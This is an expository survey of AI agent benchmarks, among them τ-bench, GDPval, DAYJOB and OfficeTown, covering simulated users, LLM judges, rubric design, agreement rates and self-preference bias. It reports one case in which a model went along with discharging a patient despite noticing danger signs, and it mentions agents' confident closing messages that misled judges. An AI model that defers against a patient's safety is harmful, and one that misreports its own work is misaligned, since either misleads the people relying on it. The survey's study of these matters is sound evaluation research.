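*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Apple, grades the simulated user as well as the agent. In its 258 tasks, a user played by GPT-5.4 sends an agent photographs, documents or screenshots over several messages. One LLM judge checks the agent's work, and another checks whether the user passed on the whole request, sounded natural, kept its facts consistent and sent the right images.

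To check the LLM judge's grades of the simulated user, one person read 100 conversations and found the user's behaviour acceptable in 90. The standard was lenient, since slightly unnatural messages and conversations that ended early could still pass. The judge agreed with the person in 77 cases, fewer than the 90 it would have matched by approving every conversation. It caught only four of the ten bad conversations and rejected 17 of the good ones.

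Ma and colleagues also removed the conversations in which the judge had given the user a failing grade, and the ranking of agents hardly changed. This is weak evidence that bad users don't affect the ranking, because the judge missed most of the bad users in the sample. Agents with higher scores also tended to have better-rated users. Ma and colleagues argue that poor agents confuse the user, which is plausible because every agent dealt with the same simulator. The judge may also have marked the user down when a conversation ended badly.

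The LLM that judged the agent's work was more reliable, agreeing with the majority of three experts in 86 of 100 cases. Ma and colleagues compared its verdicts with a separate score for how closely the final data matched the expected changes. About half of the runs that scored at least 0.8 out of 1 still failed the judge's review, usually because of a wrong detail, a missed instruction or an unwanted change. τ-bench's all-or-nothing comparison would catch many of these errors, but relaxing it to accept near matches would let them through.

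### A customer with a phone

In τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, the customer can only talk. In June 2025, τ²-bench added a telecom company whose customers also have to operate their phones. For example, the agent can switch on roaming in the company's system, but only the customer can turn off airplane mode on the phone. The simulated customer has 30 tools for inspecting and changing a mock phone.

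Barres and colleagues built these tasks from small components. Each component has a function that creates a fault, one or more steps that repair it, and a check that the repair worked. A program combined the components into 2,285 tasks, and the benchmark uses 114 of them. The program also verified that each task passes its check after all the repair steps and not before, so an agent can't pass one of these repair tasks by doing nothing. SWE-bench's fail-to-pass tests work in much the same way.

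The phone also lets the simulated customer look up what the screen shows when the agent asks, instead of making up an answer. Barres and colleagues credit this for the telecom customers' lower error rate. This approach works because a phone has a limited number of settings, and it would be harder to use for a customer who is choosing a flight.

Models solved fewer telecom tasks when they had to guide a simulated customer through using the phone than when they controlled it themselves. GPT-4.1 solved 34% of the tasks when guiding the customer, and 18 percentage points more when it controlled the phone. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the difference was 25 points. Results tended to be better when the simulated customer was described as comfortable with technology than when the customer was described as anxious about it.

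### Corrections and harder tasks

Many of the original answer keys were wrong. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench's airline tasks keeps only 26 of the 50. In some of the 24 excluded tasks, the answer key required the agent to cancel a flight that the policy forbade it to cancel, so an agent that obeyed the policy failed. Other excluded tasks gave the wrong passenger details, left the request ambiguous or depended on dates that had passed.

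Sierra released τ³-bench in March 2026 with more than 75 fixes, by Sierra's count. They removed wrong expected actions, clarified instructions and replaced impossible requirements. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announcement credits many of the fixes to an audit by Amazon and to outside contributors, including Anthropic. The corrections took almost two years of public use, even though each answer key was only a short list of database changes.

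τ³-bench also adds a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. Sierra reports that a task requires information from 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls on average. At launch, the best model, GPT-5.2, solved about 25% of these tasks. When it received exactly the documents it needed, the figure rose only to about 40%, so finding the rules was only part of the difficulty.

In another addition, the simulated customer speaks to the agent, sometimes with an accent, background noise and a bad connection. Text agents that reason before answering solved about 85% of the same kinds of task at launch. Voice agents solved 31–51% with clear sound and 26–38% under realistic conditions. Often the agent misheard a name or an email address and could not verify the customer, so it failed before reaching the request. *τ-Voice* attributes 79–90% of failures to the agent rather than the simulation.

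### Current scores

The most recent result for the airline tasks is from October 29, 2026, when OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, ranked Claude Fable 5 first. Inspect Evals, a public collection of evaluation software, lists GPT-5's scores from the official leaderboard. The banking and voice results date from the launch of τ³-bench, so they are of little use for judging the newest models.

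| Tasks | Model | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench airline | Claude Fable 5 | 79.9% |
| τ²-bench airline | GPT-5 | 62.5% |
| τ²-bench retail | GPT-5 | 81.6% |
| τ²-bench telecom | GPT-5 | 95.8% |
| τ³-bench banking | GPT-5.2 | about 25% |
| τ³-bench voice, realistic conditions | Three voice models | 26–38% |

Telecom was the hardest of the three τ²-bench domains in 2025, but GPT-5's score there leaves little room for improvement. Airline scores are harder to interpret. Inspect Evals ran GPT-5 once on each of the 50 tasks and got 58.0%, with a standard error of seven points, so a lead of a few points in a single run is weak evidence that one agent is better. On the 26 airline tasks that Princeton considers sound, the best agent listed reaches 83.1%, so it fails about one attempt in six even without the known faulty tasks.

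## GDPval: tasks written by professionals and graded by blind comparison

τ-bench can leave its grading to a program because each task has one correct final database. A legal brief or a nursing care plan has no such key, and two good ones can differ in almost every line. OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025 to test work of this kind. Professionals wrote its 1,320 tasks, and other people from the same occupation grade a model's work by comparing it with the author's own, without being told which is which.

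### How OpenAI chose 44 occupations

*GDPval* takes its name from gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, such as manufacturing, health care and finance. Within each sector, they looked at occupations done mostly on a computer and took those with the highest total pay.

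GDPval used O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation, to find these occupations. GPT-4o labelled every task as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of it, with frequent and important tasks counting for more. Workers in the 44 chosen occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total.

GDPval has 30 tasks for each occupation, five of which are public. General and operations managers earn $477 billion a year in total and concierges earn $1.8 billion, but both occupations count equally in the average, so a GDPval score is not a share of economic value, despite the name.

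### Authors and reviewers

Task writers needed at least four years in the occupation and a record of promotion and management. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI accepted fewer than 10% of applicants, and those it accepted had an average of 14 years of experience.

A task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable, which is the finished work of the professional who wrote the task. These professionals estimated how long the work takes, and reviewers checked the estimates. The median public task takes about five hours and the longest takes 100.

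Each task then went through several checks:

- An OpenAI model flagged tasks that didn't fit the occupation, weren't mainly computer work, looked like five minutes' work or lacked files. Authors could overrule it.
- A general reviewer checked that the task met the project's requirements.
- A reviewer from the occupation judged whether the task was typical and whether a colleague could complete it with the information given.
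- Another expert sent comments back to the author until the task met the required standard.

Each task received at least three human reviews, and five on average. OpenAI recruited most reviewers from among the best task writers, and its researchers kept checking tasks after reviewers had approved them. The reviewer from the task's occupation was meant to catch gaps like the one in pylint-4551, but some still got through. The experts who later graded the public tasks rated 89% of them well specified, 8% underspecified and 3% overspecified.

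### A stage plan for a touring band

Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* reproduces one of the public tasks, which is for audio and video technicians. The technician for a five-member band going on tour has to draw a one-page stage plan for the venues. The two main singers use earpieces but also want to hear themselves through a wedge, a loudspeaker on the floor. The drummer also sings and wants to hear both main singers through the drum wedge. The bass player also plays accordion and acoustic guitar, and each of these needs a box to connect it to the sound system.

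The deliverable is a landscape PDF with the front of the stage at the bottom of the page. It must show equipment icons, a label for each musician's microphone and wedge, and numbered lists of inputs and outputs.

A grader can check some of this against the request. There should be seven outputs, five for the wedges and two for the earpieces. The request numbers the wedges counterclockwise from stage right, which is the performers' right as they face the audience and the left side of the page. The correct order is bass, first singer, second singer, guitar, drums. A model that takes "stage right" to mean the right side of the page will draw the band in mirror image.

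Other qualities are a matter of judgment, such as whether a sound engineer could read the plan at a glance. The request also places the drums "center down stage", which is at the front, where the singers would normally stand. One grader might mark a plan down for following that instruction, and another might do so for ignoring it.

### Blind comparison and what it costs

The grader sees the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranks the deliverables and explains the ranking in writing. Each of the model's deliverables therefore beats, ties with or loses to the human one. Epoch AI notes that the public leaderboard reports both the share of wins and the share of wins plus ties, so a headline figure could be either one.

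Comparing two deliverables controls for the grader's strictness, which METR had to correct for afterwards. A strict grader judges both strictly, so the human work provides a baseline every time.

The blinding is imperfect. OpenAI removed model names from the files but did not change the style. Its own models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A grader who recognised the AI's work could have favoured it or marked it down.

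Grading is also expensive. A comparison takes more than an hour on average, and graders who were seeing a task for the first time needed 109 minutes, worth $86 at median wages. At that rate, one comparison for each of the 220 public tasks would take about 400 hours and cost about $19,000.

For its main results, OpenAI ran each model three times per task and had three people grade each deliverable, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Even at one hour each, these would take one person nearly a year of full-time work. At the first-time rate, the grading would take about 3,600 hours and cost about $170,000. By comparison, Barres and colleagues could run all of τ²-bench once for about $40.

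### An automated grader and how to read its agreement

OpenAI also trained a version of GPT-5 to predict which deliverable an expert would prefer. Its predictions matched the experts' preferences 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time.

Patwardhan and colleagues score a verdict as 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the human's is better and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two verdicts is 1 minus the absolute difference between their scores. It is 1 when the verdicts are identical, 0.5 when only one is a tie, and 0 when they favor opposite sides. The published agreement figures are averages over many deliverables.

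Two graders who picked winners at random would agree 50% of the time. If they also chose ties a third of the time, they would score about 56%, because a tie loses at most half the credit. The automated grader's agreement with experts is about three-quarters of the way from 50% to the agreement between two experts, a far larger share than the best model reached on TASTE.

The chance level of agreement between a grader and the experts also depends on the model being tested. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work 12.5% of the time, so a grader that never opened the files and always chose the human's work would have agreed with them in up to 87.5% of cases. If experts preferred a model's work half the time, the same grader would agree with them in only 50% of cases.

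Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for the weakest models, both among experts and between experts and the automated grader. They add that weak work is easier to tell apart from a professional's. The automated grader is least dependable on the strongest models, the ones most people want to compare.

The automated grader may also favour models related to it. It agreed with experts less on work from strong OpenAI models, which fits earlier research showing that LLMs prefer their own output. An outside test also suggests this bias. Inspect Evals' *GDPval* reports that the automated grader gave GPT-5, at low reasoning effort, a score of 47.3% (margin of error about six points), while the official leaderboard gave the same model 34.6%, even with ties counted as successes. The outside run used different tools, so bias may explain only part of the gap. OpenAI's *Measuring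 the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) calls the grader experimental and less reliable than experts, and says the company does not use it to replace them.

### What 71% agreement between experts means

Experts can disagree because one of them made a mistake, they value different things, or the request is ambiguous, and the remedy depends on which of these is the cause.

Suppose every comparison has a right answer and each expert independently misses it 18% of the time. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so they would agree about 70.5% of the time (0.82² + 0.18²). More graders would then help, because a majority of three would be right about 91% of the time.

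In the 2025 results, Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. An expert who cares about how a slide deck looks and one who checks the sums can reach opposite verdicts without either being wrong. Adding more graders can't settle this kind of disagreement, because a majority vote would show only which preference is more common.

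Underspecified tasks need rewriting, but they probably explain little of the disagreement. Even if experts agreed only half the time on the 8% of tasks they rated underspecified, those tasks would account for about four of the 29 points. This estimate relies on the experts' own ratings, which may miss some underspecified tasks, since a grader who settled on one reading of "center down stage" may never have noticed the other.

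OpenAI's figures don't show how much of the graders' disagreement came from mistakes and how much from taste. Sorting the disagreements by the graders' written reasons might show this, much as Baig and colleagues did with their recorded discussions.

The cause of the experts' disagreement also determines how often any grader could match an individual expert. If the disagreement comes from random mistakes, a perfect grader would do so 82% of the time. If instead the experts all agree on 42% of comparisons and split evenly on the rest, they would still agree 71% of the time overall, and no grader could do better than that. The highest possible agreement rate is therefore between 71% and 82%, ignoring ties, and the automated grader's 66% may be close to it or well below it.

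### Better than a professional's work, or good enough to use

A comparison shows which of two deliverables an expert prefers. Both could be excellent, and both could be useless.

OpenAI had other experts rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a human's work. They judged about 29% unfit for use, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer. In another 23% of ratings, the new expert thought the model's work was better than the human's. The remaining 48% or so were acceptable but weaker, so the losing deliverables were often still usable.

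Nobody rated the winning deliverables this way. A model can win because the professional made a worse mistake. In a win rate, a loss caused by a dangerous error also counts the same as one caused by a dull layout.

The question of fitness decides whether a model saves any time. According to OpenAI, models completed the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts, before counting any human oversight. Patwardhan and colleagues add the oversight with a simple formula. The model does the task in time M, an expert reviews the result in time R and, unless the model won, does the whole task again in time H. If the model wins with probability w, the expected time is

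M + R + (1 − w)H.

For GPT-5, M was about 4.5 minutes, R was 109 minutes, H was 404 minutes and w was 39%. The total is about 360 minutes, so the expert works only 1.12 times as fast as without the model. With GPT-4o, the expert would have been slower. Even with a model that won every time, the expert would work only about 3.6 times as fast, because reviewing its output would still take 109 minutes.

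The formula assumes that an expert redoes every deliverable that didn't win, which underestimates the benefit of using a model because many of those deliverables were usable. It also overestimates the benefit by leaving out the harm from a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses.

An evaluator can also ask directly whether the work is good enough. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) judged models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, by the standard they apply to people. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Months earlier, the older GPT-5.5 had matched or beaten the professional in 84.9% of GDPval comparisons. The tasks differ, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable, but a model can score high on GDPval and still produce work that an employer would send back.

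### One request and no questions

GDPval gives the model the whole task at once. The model can't ask what the client meant, show a draft or respond to comments. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who may have to talk to a client before deciding that a brief is the right document, whereas GDPval starts after that decision. It also leaves out tasks that depend on private personal data, proprietary software, conversations with other people or a lot of unwritten knowledge.

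To test GPT-5 with less help, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the requests to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find data in the files and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. The researchers tested only this model, on an early version of the tasks, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how newer models would do.

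The lack of revision also lowers scores, because an agent can lose a comparison over a fault that a manager would have pointed out at once. For example, black squares appeared in more than half of GPT-5's PDFs. OpenAI added general instructions to look at the finished pages before submitting them, and the share of runs in which the agent did so rose from 15% to 97%. The squares disappeared and the win rate rose by five percentage points, so some of the earlier losses came from unchecked drafts.

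### GDPval scores since 2025

Scores have risen since the original results in September 2025, when the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues' 2026 conference poster on *GDPval* reports a top result of roughly 74%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (April 2026) gives 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

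Scores this high may be close to the method's maximum. If experts still chose the wrong deliverable 18% of the time, a model whose work was better on every task would win only 82% of its comparisons. Experts probably make fewer mistakes when one deliverable is clearly better, so the real limit could be higher. But a difference of a few points between two models near the top is hard to interpret.

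### GDPval-AA, a version without people

Artificial Analysis avoids this limit in its version, GDPval-AA, by comparing models with each other on the 220 public tasks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each model works in the same agent harness, with web search and a computer for running code. It has up to 250 turns to finish and still can't ask the user anything.

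An LLM judge then compares two models' deliverables for the same task, shown in random order without the models' names. Artificial Analysis picks the judge for each comparison from GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5, with Gemini judging all tasks that include audio or video. The verdicts determine each model's Elo rating, a measure also used in chess, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fixed at 1600. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons.

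These are some of the ratings from late November 2026:

| Model | Rating | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1866 | ±26 |
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 1857 | ±25 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1856 | ±27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1838 | ±23 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1830 | ±27 |
| Qwen4 Max (Alibaba) | 1809 | ±24 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1733 | ±24 |

The first three are effectively tied. A nine-point lead means winning about 51% of comparisons, and the margins of error are much larger than nine points.

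Using judges from three companies should reduce favouritism. Meta's model and Kimi are level with the leader although neither developer has a judge on the panel, and no OpenAI model is in the top 15 although OpenAI has one, which is mildly reassuring. But all the judges are LLMs and may share blind spots. Without a human deliverable, the ratings also don't show how the work compares with a professional's, and an error made by every model, such as drawing the band in mirror image, would not change them.

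Artificial Analysis dropped GDPval-AA from its overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, in version 5.0 and now reports it separately. The largest share of the index's knowledge-work score now comes from AA-Briefcase. Its 91 tasks are set in business projects that last several weeks and come with thousands of source files. Its grading combines comparisons with rubrics, which are lists of separately scored criteria.

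GDPval's choice of occupations has critics too. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue that selecting fields by their share of GDP or from O*NET is a mistake, because AI's effects are very uneven and many tasks can't justify the price of the best models. Their benchmark, GDPx, leaves out government and real estate and concentrates on fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and law. That choice is reasonable for tracking what the most expensive models add, but it would be a poor one for measuring how much ordinary office work AI can do, because that also requires testing jobs such as concierge and order clerk.

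## Rubrics written by experts and applied by models

GDPval needs a professional to read every deliverable, so the grading work grows with each new model. With a rubric, experts write down once, in advance, what good work must contain, and an LLM judge checks every agent's work against that list. In *DAYJOB*, Finley, Panavas and colleagues (2026) ran 30 model configurations five times on each of 130 tasks in health care and finance. That makes 19,500 pieces of work, which would take one person about ten years of full-time work to grade at one hour each.

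### A rubric for a loan memo

Suppose a bakery asks a bank for a $400,000 loan, and an agent has to write a one-page memo recommending a decision. The accounts show that the bakery had $120,000 available for loan payments last year. Payments on the new loan would be $80,000 a year, and the bank wants the available money to be at least 1.25 times the payments. The ratio appears to be 1.5, but $30,000 of the money was a one-time insurance payout for a damaged oven. Without it, the ratio is 90,000/80,000, or 1.125, which is below the bank's minimum.

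A loan officer might start with the criterion "The memo accurately analyses the bakery's ability to repay." Two graders could easily disagree about whether a memo meets it, and a judge that misses the insurance payout would accept a coverage ratio of 1.5. A checkable version is "The memo gives a coverage ratio between 1.12 and 1.13." The officer has already done the difficult work of spotting the payout and calculating the ratio, so the judge only has to find the number in the memo.

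The table shows how two memos score on a full rubric. The optimistic one takes the accounts at face value and recommends the loan. The cautious one gets the decision right but leaves out some details and runs to a second page.

| Criterion | Weight | Optimistic memo | Cautious memo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a coverage ratio between 1.12 and 1.13 | 5 | No | Yes |
| Advises against approving the loan as requested | 5 | No | Yes |
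| States the amount requested | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the date of the building's last valuation | 2 | Yes | No |
| Names the owner as guarantor | 2 | Yes | No |
| Fits on one page | 1 | Yes | No |
| Score if all criteria count equally | | 67% | 50% |
| Score with these weights | | 38% | 69% |

A weighted score is the total weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight of all criteria. Here, weighting ranks the two memos in the opposite order than counting the criteria equally would. If a memo had to meet every criterion to pass, both would fail, so the score would no longer distinguish a bad loan from a missing date.

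A memo can also meet all six criteria and be useless. It might give a coverage ratio of 1.125 in a table and 1.5 in the summary, or mention a tax debt that the agent invented. The officer could add "Does not give any other coverage ratio", but this would also fail a memo that mentions 1.5 to explain why it is wrong. Officers can also prohibit only the errors they foresee. Someone comparing two whole memos, as GDPval's graders do, has a better chance of noticing the invented debt.

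### What a DAYJOB task contains

The data company Surge AI built DAYJOB with professionals who had done the work themselves, including a senior portfolio manager and a pediatric endocrinologist. It has 50 healthcare tasks, which would take a professional an estimated 13.6 hours each on average, and 80 finance tasks, which would take an estimated 16.6 hours each. Finley and colleagues do not say how long a task took to write.

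The agent receives a short request like one a colleague would send, averaging 49 words in health care and 81 in finance, compared with 337 in GDPval's public tasks. It also gets a folder of files, averaging about 20 in health care and 26 in finance, some of them irrelevant or out of date. It can't search the web or ask questions.

In one finance task, a colleague asks whether anything should stop the first reports for a new client's investment fund from going out that day. One screen in the files shows a South African share price in cents, but someone entered it as rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears as $26 million. The rubric has 20 criteria, which require the agent to find this error, put the overstatement between $25.5 million and $25.9 million, and recommend holding the reports until someone corrects it. The agent must also find two smaller pricing errors and must not flag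 as wrong a share whose price is correct after a stock split.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found the two smaller errors and correctly recommended holding the reports, but it missed the $25.7 million error. The reports would still have gone to the client with that error after the fund's staff had fixed the other two.

Other criteria require the agent to recognize when to doubt a request. In one task, an urgent-care clinician asks the agent to interpret lab results before discharging a patient with "textbook Bell's Palsy", a usually harmless facial paralysis. The chart also mentions slightly slurred speech and neck pain after moving furniture, which could be signs of a torn artery. The rubric requires the agent to challenge the diagnosis and recommend an urgent transfer. GPT-5.6 Sol noticed that the symptoms might be linked to a torn artery but still went along with the discharge.

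The median rubric has 47.5 criteria in health care and 57.5 in finance. Prohibitions make up 16% of the healthcare criteria and 8% of those in the public finance tasks. Every task went through three layers of review for correctness, completeness and solvability.

### DAYJOB's judge and its scores

The judge is an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8. It works in the same environment as the agent it grades, opens the finished files, recalculates figures and gives evidence for each verdict. Its instructions tell it not to accept the agent's closing message as evidence of what a file contains, a sensible defence against the confident wording that misled Advani's judges.

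An attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. These are the pass rates from September 2026, before the release of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra:

| Model | Health care | Finance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 24.7% | 23.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.6% | 21.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.6% | 19.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 8.4% | 14.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 7.8% | 14.8% |
| Median of the 30 configurations | 0.6% | 2.5% |

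Claude Opus 5.5 cost an average of $7.10 per attempt in health care and $11.47 in finance, so its 650 attempts cost about $6,400, not including the judge.

An agent can have a low pass rate even when its work is mostly right. If it has an independent 97% chance of meeting each of 47 criteria, it will meet all of them in only about 24% of attempts. Claude Opus 5.5's healthcare score rose to 37.8% when Finley and colleagues allowed one missed criterion, and to 62.4% when they required only 90% of the criteria.

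Because DAYJOB's criteria are unweighted, an attempt can pass the lower thresholds while missing an important criterion. In the fund task, an attempt could miss only the criterion about holding the reports and still meet 95% of the rubric. A better rule would require some criteria and give partial credit for the others.

*OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this by having experts rate the criteria for its 406 office tasks as critical, major, minor or optional. GPT-5.6 Terra had a higher average weighted score than Claude Opus 5.5 (76.1 against 67.5) but completed fewer tasks in full (39.4% against 50.7%). A company might prefer Terra if its staff will finish the drafts, but Opus if it wants to use the work unchanged. GPT-6 Astra completed the most tasks in full, 74.4%, but missed at least one critical requirement in about a fifth of all tasks.

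DAYJOB's strict rule also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of the criteria an agent has met, a flawless deliverable with 47 criteria will fail about 38% of the time. Finley and colleagues publish no comparison between the judge's verdicts and those of experts, and no score for human professionals. The score a perfect agent would get is therefore unknown and may be well below 100%.

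### Giving more of the writing to models

DAYJOB's experts had to produce about 50 criteria for a typical task. Several other benchmarks tried to reduce that load:

- Zhao, Tu and colleagues' *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) has 120 tasks, each a sequence of five linked assignments from one job.
- Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *XpertBench*, collected 1,346 tasks in fields such as law, finance and education.
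- Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *JobBench*, built 130 tasks around duties that workers said they would like to hand over to AI.

The table compares them with OfficeTown, from the most expert writing to the least.

| Benchmark | What experts did | What models did before grading |
|---|---|---|
| *Continual Learning Exam* | Wrote the tasks and all criteria, and reviewed each other's work | Reviewed drafts and attempted the tasks |
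| *XpertBench* | Wrote tasks and reference answers, revised and weighted the criteria | Drafted the criteria |
| JobBench | Sketched the tasks and their standards, polished the result and removed weak criteria | Helped expand sketches into files, instructions and criteria, then audited and attempted the tasks |
| OfficeTown | Suggested changes to tasks and criteria and rated their importance | Simulated the offices that produced the tasks, drafted and checked the criteria, and attempted tasks |

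In *Continual Learning Exam*, the reviewing agent checks each draft task for leaked answers, criteria that nobody could verify and input files that are not authentic. It also attempts the whole task. Two people then review the draft independently, and both must accept it. The agent filters out the weakest drafts, but an author may have to revise a task several times before it reaches the human reviewers, who still check everything by hand, so the method probably improves quality more than it saves time.

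OfficeTown saves more of the experts' time. In its simulated companies, models play employees who assign each other work, and the developers turn some of these assignments into tasks. A model then drafts the criteria. The 71 experts reviewed 1,051 candidate tasks with 32,274 criteria and proposed 3,842 changes, roughly one for every eight criteria. If they spent a minute on each criterion, the review took about 540 hours, or 1.3 hours for each of the 406 tasks that Wei and colleagues kept. The minute is a guess, but writing the same criteria from scratch would surely have taken longer.

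The experts may have made few changes because the drafts were good, or because experts tend to accept a plausible list. They could report missing requirements, but noticing that a criterion is missing is harder than correcting one on the page. For example, an expert who reads twenty sensible criteria about a fund's prices may never open the screen that quotes one of those prices in cents.

Wei and colleagues also edited tasks and selected criteria after the review, without further human checks, and 12 of the final tasks have no expert feedback on record. They leave comparing the simulated work with real professional practice to future research. Until someone makes that comparison, OfficeTown mainly tests office work as models portray it.

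*LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) saved time by reusing criteria across tasks. In its main set of 33 tasks, an agent turns a design made in Figma, an interface design program, into a working website. Four experienced engineers wrote a guide to the workflow and four rubrics that apply to every task. The rubrics refer to events that a judge can find in the trajectory, such as the agent creating a file of the design's colours and styles before it builds the parts of the page. A judge can check this without deciding whether the agent planned well.

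Reused criteria can't cover what is special about each design. They also reward one procedure, whereas Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of steps. The agents did at least receive the guide before they started.

### Filtering tasks by what models can do

Checking that a task is solvable usually requires an expert to do it, but Li and colleagues used trial runs by agents instead. After an automatic audit and a review by the annotators, several agents attempted each candidate task several times. Li and colleagues kept a task only if its runs together satisfied more than 90% of its rubric. About 71% of the candidates passed all three filters, and agents had satisfied 95.4% of the final rubrics at least once.

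Trial runs are an easy way to find impossible requirements, such as a figure that appears nowhere in the files. But filtering by trial runs also removes tasks with fair requirements that current models can't meet. If a task has 20 scored items and no agent satisfies the three hardest, the pooled share is 85% and the filter drops the task. An expert may have added those three items because models tend to miss them. Such a task could stay if it had a reference solution from a person.

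The filter also depends on the judge's accuracy. If a lenient judge accepts even one wrong answer, that pass counts as evidence that the requirement is achievable.

*XpertBench* has the opposite bias, because its developers chose tasks that were hard for current models. This leaves room for models to improve, but a faulty task also looks hard, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified showed. The experts' reference answers and reviews should remove some of these faults.

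Li and colleagues' filter raises scores and *XpertBench*'s lowers them, so the percentages are a poor guide to the two sets' relative difficulty. The best scores in the papers were 45.9% for Claude Opus 4.7 on JobBench's harder half and 66.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 on *XpertBench*.

Models that write or grade tasks may also favour models from the same company. A Claude model grades DAYJOB, where Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 13 points in health care. On OfficeTown, GPT-6 Astra leads Opus 5.5 by 24 points. Wei and colleagues list full settings for only one OfficeTown company, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 played its staff. Favouritism would produce this pattern, but so could differences in the tasks and in how much reasoning the models were allowed. Grok 4.7 beat every GPT-5.6 model on OfficeTown, which counts against a general preference for OpenAI's models. Having judge models from several companies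 grade the same work, as Artificial Analysis does, would help separate these explanations.

### Criteria from models compared with criteria from experts

Gupta and Chandwani had three LLM judges from different companies grade 92 website runs twice, once with eight rubrics written by a model and once with four written by engineers. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1, the judges' average agreement was 0.46 with the model's rubrics and 0.60 with the engineers'.

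This is encouraging for expert-written rubrics, but the two sets also differed in length and content. Judges may find it easier to agree on four broad rubrics than on eight. A fairer test would compare sets with the same number of rubrics, covering the same aspects of the work.

LLM judges that agree with each other can still be wrong. One expert compared pairs of the finished websites and rated the winners. On individual runs, this expert's agreement with the LLM judges was only 0.08 for the quality of the website and 0.06 for the process. The low process figure is less surprising, since the expert looked at websites and the judges looked at trajectories. The expert and the judges agreed that Google's Gemini was the weakest of the three main agents. So the scores may be good enough to identify a clearly weaker agent, but developers shouldn't use them to decide whether a particular website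 is acceptable.

### Agreement with experts on single criteria and whole tasks

*Continual Learning Exam* reports much better agreement between its judge and human graders. People independently labelled 732 criteria from 60 submissions, then resolved their disagreements. The judge, which runs on DeepSeek V4 Flash, matched the resulting labels on 96.9% of the criteria. When it graded another 556 criteria three times each, its results were identical across all three runs for 553 of them.

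Its criteria probably explain much of the difference from LH-Bench. For each criterion, the author specifies a single expected result and the evidence needed to verify it, whereas LH-Bench's judges score from 1 to 5. The human labellers also answered the same questions as the judge.

But a submission must satisfy every criterion to pass, so agreement on single criteria can overstate how reliable the final grades are. The judge's grades differed from people's on 23 criteria. Depending on how these were spread across submissions, they could have changed anywhere from 0 to 23 of the 60 final grades. The checked submissions also averaged 12 criteria each, compared with 27 in the whole benchmark, and a longer list gives the judge more chances to make a mistake.

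An early mistake is especially damaging here, because an agent has to pass each assignment to reach the next, and those it doesn't reach count as failed. If a grader wrongly failed a first assignment, the agent could lose credit for up to five assignments. The best agent, Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code harness, completed 42.2% of the 600 assignments with one submission each, and 47.7% when it could revise failed work once after a hint about what was wrong. The first run cost $411 and the second $721.

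For each task in *XpertBench*, experts grade one answer by GPT-5 and explain every verdict. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives this example before it grades other models' answers. The share of cases in which the judge and experts agreed was 52 percentage points higher than the share in which they disagreed, so they agreed 76% of the time if every case was one or the other. Preparing the examples took so much expert work that the developers used only 245 of the 1,346 tasks for their main results. The judge gave its own model the lowest score of the 14 listed, so it shows no obvious preference for its own answers.

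Li and colleagues compared their judge with another model instead. Grok 4.1 Fast and Claude Opus 4.5 gave agents average scores within 0.7 points of each other, and using Grok cut the cost of grading a full run of 65 tasks from about $40 to $2, or three cents per task. This is a good reason to use the cheaper model, but it is weak evidence that either model grades as an expert would, because two judges can give the same average while disagreeing about which criteria an agent met, and both can overlook the same mistake.

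### RAND's comparison of grading methods

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, tested automated graders on work that experts had already scored: student essays, long answers about biology, agents' attempts to order DNA, and responses to harmful requests. It measured the average gap between the automated score and the expert's as a share of the scale, so a gap of 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 6 counts as a 10% error.

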